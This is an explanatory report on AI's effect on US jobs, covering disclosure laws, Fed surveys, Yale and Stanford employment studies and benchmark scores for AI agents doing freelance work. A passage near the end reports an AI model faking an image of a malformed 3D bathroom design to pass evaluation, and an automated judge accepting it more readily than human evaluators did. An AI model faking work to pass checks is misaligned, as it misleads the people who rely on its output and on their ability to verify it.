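The result is some evidence that employers hide AI's role, but not proof, because AI cuts are concentrated in a small number of large companies and many notices come from businesses that have closed a site or lost a contract. If AI had contributed to layoffs at 1% of employers, a random sample of 160 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them. At 5%, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

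Amazon's answer is also defensible, because Jassy was predicting what AI would do, while the form covers the reason for particular job losses. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres could also answer no, because automation hasn't taken over anyone's work. Visa's cuts are included in the private count but might not require a yes in New York.

The public would learn little about the three October plans from the question. Kroger is based in Ohio. Microsoft's exit offer doesn't require a notice because the law excludes people who leave voluntarily. Barclays has a large office in New York, but it could lay off 200 people from different teams there without reaching the 250-person threshold, if they made up less than a third of the staff.

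### The federal bill and a Californian proposal

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require much more disclosure. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. The Senate referred it to its labour committee, and it has not become law.

The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor, which could extend the requirement to some large private companies. Each report would give the number of people the employer had laid off because of AI, the number it had hired because of AI, the positions it had left unfilled and the employees it was retraining. The department would then publish summaries.

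Reports on hiring and vacancies would show when companies leave roles unfilled, which layoff counts miss. When Meta left 6,000 roles open, for example, nobody lost a job, so neither a WARN notice nor the JOLTS figure for layoffs would record it. Hiring figures would also show whether a company was cutting its workforce or mostly replacing some employees with others, as it would be if it laid off 1,000 people and hired 900 AI engineers.

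California's SB 951, a bill introduced in early 2026, proposed that employers give the state and affected workers 90 days' warning before technology displaces those workers. The warning could give them time to look for work or training, whereas the federal bill's quarterly statistics would arrive after many had left.

### Would compulsory reporting produce better figures?

Supporters of mandatory reporting have a good case against the present system, in which companies choose when and how to talk about AI to investors who may reward them for it. A legal duty would make every large employer answer the same question, including those that now say nothing. Governments could use the answers to decide which occupations need help with retraining. Journalists could compare what a company told the Department of Labor with what it told shareholders, and question a chief executive who boasted about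 replacing staff with AI but reported no such cuts.

The question may have no correct answer. In the earlier example of the bank that merged its databases, AI accounted for either five or 12 of the lost jobs. If a form allowed only one number, the bank would have to choose. Two banks with identical cuts could honestly report different figures, and their total would look more exact than it is.

Defining the types of AI-related job cuts can help a little. A law could require employers to report task substitution and budget reallocation separately, so that Meta and a company like Klarna would report their reasons under different categories. It could not settle how to divide a job loss among several causes. Employers might also leave out cases where AI tools let a smaller team do the same work, unless the form specifically listed them.

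Incentives may be the more serious problem, because they affect even the easy cases. Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted that if Montefiore's software counts as AI, the hospital's new contract with the nurses' union would require it to meet union leaders. An employer in that position has a reason not to call its software AI. Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful about what they announce, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. In the worst case, employers would report no AI-related job cuts under a reporting law, and the law would also discourage the voluntary statements that researchers use now.

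Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. If a quarterly report took 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost an employer $16,000 a year. That would be negligible for Microsoft but might matter to a small listed company. Reliable answers would cost more, because someone would have to trace each lost job to a tool, a budget decision or a fall in demand, and lawyers would want to check the result.

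Regulators could avoid some of these problems by asking employers for facts instead of causes. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its union disagreed about whether a voice bot had made 45 jobs unnecessary. The number of calls that reached staff before and after the bot's launch would have largely settled the dispute. Employers often have such records, but they may object that the figures reveal too much to competitors. Work such as writing legal advice or designing products is also harder to count than phone calls.

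Confidentiality might also encourage honest answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already promises not to publish individual employers' answers to JOLTS, so if it added a question about AI, a company could not lift its share price or placate a union by slanting its reply. The public could not check a particular company's claim, but the national total would probably be more accurate than one built from press releases. But the person who fills in the survey often works in payroll and may know only how many people left, not why.

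## What surveys and employment data say about AI and job losses

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys employers about AI and publishes only the combined results. In August 2026, 4% of AI-using service firms in its region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Economists have also found little sign that AI has affected total employment. Evidence is stronger that AI makes it harder for young people to get a first job in occupations such as software development, though how much harder is still disputed.

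### What employers report when investors aren't listening

The New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, surveys businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. Each August since 2024, it has asked whether they used AI in their business processes in the previous six months and how they changed their workforces as a result. Firms that used AI only to search for information don't count as users.

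*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives the latest results. The share of service firms using AI rose from 40% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The table's last column shows the 2026 answers multiplied by that 61%. The 2025 retraining figure comes from Fortune (2025).

| Response to AI | AI-using service firms, 2025 | AI-using service firms, 2026 | All service firms, 2026 (calculated) |
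|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| Hired more workers | Similar to 2026 | 13% | 8% |
| Retrained workers | 35% | Just over a third | About 21% |

AI layoffs are still rare but have grown quickly. The share of all service firms that laid people off because of AI rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%, partly because many more firms now use AI. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year.

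These are percentages of firms, not jobs, so the 13% that hired more people don't necessarily make up for the 15% that hired fewer. One firm may have added a single AI specialist while another left 20 vacancies unfilled.

Most of these firms also use AI much less than the companies on AP's list. Three-quarters of service firms described their investment in AI as minimal to modest, and about 5% called it a major strategic investment. At the median service firm that uses AI, 17% of workers use it. The survey is therefore good evidence about ordinary employers, but it can't show whether Jack Dorsey was right about Block.

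Employers seem to overestimate how soon they will cut jobs. In August 2025, 13% of service firms expected AI layoffs within six months, according to Fortune. In the 2026 survey, 4% reported layoffs in the months after February. This doesn't test the forecast directly because it covers a later period, but the share would probably be higher if 13% had started layoffs by February.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers. A firm can need fewer workers without dismissing anyone, so this result is compatible with the New York Fed's figure of 1% for the same year.

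### The mix of occupations has changed little

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks whether AI is changing which jobs Americans do. In its update of 14 October 2026, the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

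The lab measures the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reported in October 2025. Such an index compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates, adds up the changes regardless of sign and halves the total. Suppose clerks fall from 30% of workers to 27%, nurses rise from 20% to 23%, and everyone else stays at 50%. The changes add up to 6 points, so the index is 3, meaning 3% of workers would have had to switch occupations to produce the new mix.

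In 2025, the lab found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before most workplaces had AI. The lab's researchers wrote for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found no such fall in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

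This is strong evidence against mass displacement. But an index of occupations doesn't distinguish a 23-year-old programmer from a 50-year-old one, so it could miss a large change in the ages of the people hired.

### Recent graduates in 2026

Two studies from September 2026 looked at new graduates and came to different conclusions.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at June to August 2026 because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. They compared new graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If AI were mainly hurting new graduates, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups.

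It did not rise significantly relative to either. Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader definition of unemployment that includes people outside the labor force who say they want a job. This added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in summer 2026.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, compared graduates by their college major. They measured each major's exposure to AI by identifying the occupations its recent graduates had usually entered and using estimates of how far AI could affect the tasks in those occupations. Because these measures use jobs graduates held before AI tools spread, graduates who later avoided exposed work can't distort the results. The Census Bureau's edition, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), estimates the initial fall in employment for the most exposed new graduates at 5 percentage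 points and the fall in earnings at 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Both results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost a lot of income, but she isn't unemployed. Also, only some graduates studied the most exposed majors. If they were a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the overall graduate rate by one point, which a household survey could easily miss.

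Even so, there is no sign that recent graduates in general are ending up in worse jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of them in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than it was after the 2008 recession. If AI is the cause, the damage seems limited to certain fields of study.

### The Stanford study of young workers

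The most detailed evidence of harm comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

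Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. In data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%.

A slump in software or finance probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should also have hurt older workers in the same occupations, such as 40-year-olds, and it mostly didn't.

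The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from more of them leaving. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hasn't diverged much either, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data about its model Claude to examine how people use AI in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model. It did not fall similarly where users mostly work alongside the model, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This would make sense if AI does the routine work that employers used to give beginners and makes experienced staff more productive.

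Education is one good reason not to take the 19% as AI's effect on young Americans. On a related measure, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the gap to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would favour the smaller one. But AI is especially good at knowledge people learn at university, so the adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect.

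ADP's clients also aren't typical. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The national gap was therefore almost certainly much smaller than at ADP's clients, at least until 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

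Other researchers have found both better and worse outcomes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in exposed sectors in data up to 2024. It also cites Tucker, who also worked on the study of college majors and found that exposed industries hired fewer young workers soon after ChatGPT appeared, though some of that trend may have started earlier. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers found similar effects on young workers in Britain.

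### How young people can lose out while the totals barely move

The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to, because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the workers in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so the affected group was at most 5.7% of all workers. If employment in this group is 21 points lower than it would have been, total employment is about 1.2% lower, spread over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% in that time.

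Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because more of them found work in occupations less exposed to AI.

A fall in hiring is also harder to see than a layoff. Suppose ten of a company's 100 programmers leave each year and ten graduates replace them. If the company hires only five graduates this year because its remaining programmers now use AI, its programming team shrinks by 5% without any layoffs, while its graduate hiring falls by half.

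Respondents to the New York Fed's survey reported the same pattern. Almost four times as many had slowed hiring because of AI as had laid people off. Meta's 6,000 unfilled vacancies may therefore be a more typical effect of AI than its 8,000 layoffs.

### Are companies blaming AI for ordinary job cuts?

Forrester's analysts, the economist Enrico Moretti and the writer Om Malik are among those who suspect AI washing. They argue that most of these cuts have older, more ordinary causes.

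Over-hiring during the pandemic is another explanation for the job cuts at Block and perhaps at Microsoft. Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Weak demand could explain the cuts at Coinbase and Kroger.

The national figures show little disruption, but they are a poor test of individual companies' claims that AI caused their job cuts. The announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 come to less than 0.1% of American jobs, so the Yale index would look the same whether all of those employers were telling the truth or none were. The national data do rule out, for now, the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

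The Stanford data allow a better test of the alternative causes, at least for young workers. By mid-2020, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. Over-hiring doesn't easily explain the other 17, because there was no excess left to correct. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, where one would expect over-hiring to matter most.

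Interest rates don't seem to explain the gap either. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates changes the gap by only 0.1 points, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. This isn't conclusive, because the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on software companies that had relied on low interest rates.

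Weak demand is harder to rule out as a cause. Since 2022, employers have hired and lost fewer people in every age group, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. But a general slowdown should also have hurt young people in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment grew.

Remote work remains a plausible alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss work by Lambert and Schindler, who found that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect on hiring. Managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. In their own data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains after adjusting for remote work, but Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026.

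AI seems to have changed hiring at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of technical hiring there. By August, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new tools, which suggests that the gains didn't come only from hiring better people. Anthropic sells these tools and its staff are unusually skilled at using them, so other companies probably can't expect the same results yet.

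This evidence points more to AI slowing hiring than to AI causing layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, but in their own data, young workers in exposed occupations aren't losing their jobs more often. A company that says AI allowed it to dismiss thousands of employees is therefore describing something unusual, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence, such as what work the software now does. Block offered some evidence of this kind, while Kroger has offered almost none.

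### How much paid work AI can now do

The suspicion of AI washing is also based on the belief that AI isn't good enough to replace people. Forrester's complaint about the lack of mature AI applications was fair in January 2026, but AI has become far better at doing paid work since then.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Its score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

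When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

Some of the improvement up to July came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale, gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. Employers can use the same methods, so the better setup isn't a reason to discount the result.

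A rise like this can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a company lets an agent try every project first, at $150 per attempt, which was the budget for Fable 5, and pays a freelancer $580 whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the average project costs about $640, more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, it costs about $490, a saving of 16%. The company breaks even at a success rate of about 26%, which the best score passed between July and November.

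The real costs would differ. Many attempts use less than the full budget, but the calculation leaves out the cost of having someone check whether the work is good enough.

### Why doing a project isn't the same as filling a job

A freelance project comes with a brief, the necessary files and a clear end, while much of an office job is deciding what the brief should be. A product manager at Block might spend a week finding out why restaurants have stopped using a feature, arguing with the sales team about it and persuading an engineer to drop something else. If the agent then gets a well-written brief, a person has already done most of the difficult work.

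In November, Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two models named in the title were the best available on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Reliability is another difference. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include tasks from banking, law and consulting that take professionals several hours, the best agent scores 75.5%. If an agent with that success rate did 20 such tasks for a law firm, about 15 would be right. But the firm wouldn't know which ones, so a lawyer would have to check all 20.

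Checking AI agents' work can take a lot of time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Using another AI to check the work is risky. The Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design whose 3D model was badly malformed. An executive who relied on automated checks could sincerely believe that AI was ready to replace staff when it wasn't.

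AI can reduce the number of jobs without taking over any whole job. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council did with roughly 35 staff. He thought meetings, testimony and persuading policymakers were harder to automate, so the remaining economists would spend more time on those. But EconoTimes also reports that Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. An agency may ask for more analysis when it costs less to produce.

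### Why findings from 2025 may understate the effect now

The earlier studies measured the effects of much weaker AI in far fewer workplaces. In August 2025, the New York Fed found that 1% of AI-using service firms had laid people off. Two months later, the first top score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. A year after the Fed's finding, the share of firms reporting layoffs had quadrupled, and the Stanford gap had grown from 15% to 19%.

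Employers also need time to buy and test a new tool, reorganise their teams and perhaps wait for an annual budget before changing how many people they employ. The Stanford data end in June 2026, and Fairlie and Wu's in August. Even Yale's October update came out before Fable 5.2. For many companies, any effect of the latest models would therefore appear in the 2027 figures at the earliest.

Better models may not change every workplace, though. Among firms in the New York Fed's survey that don't use AI, about half said it doesn't suit their type of work, while only about a quarter said it isn't good enough yet. A better model might lead the second group to adopt AI within months, but it will make much less difference to firms whose work doesn't suit AI, such as roofing companies.
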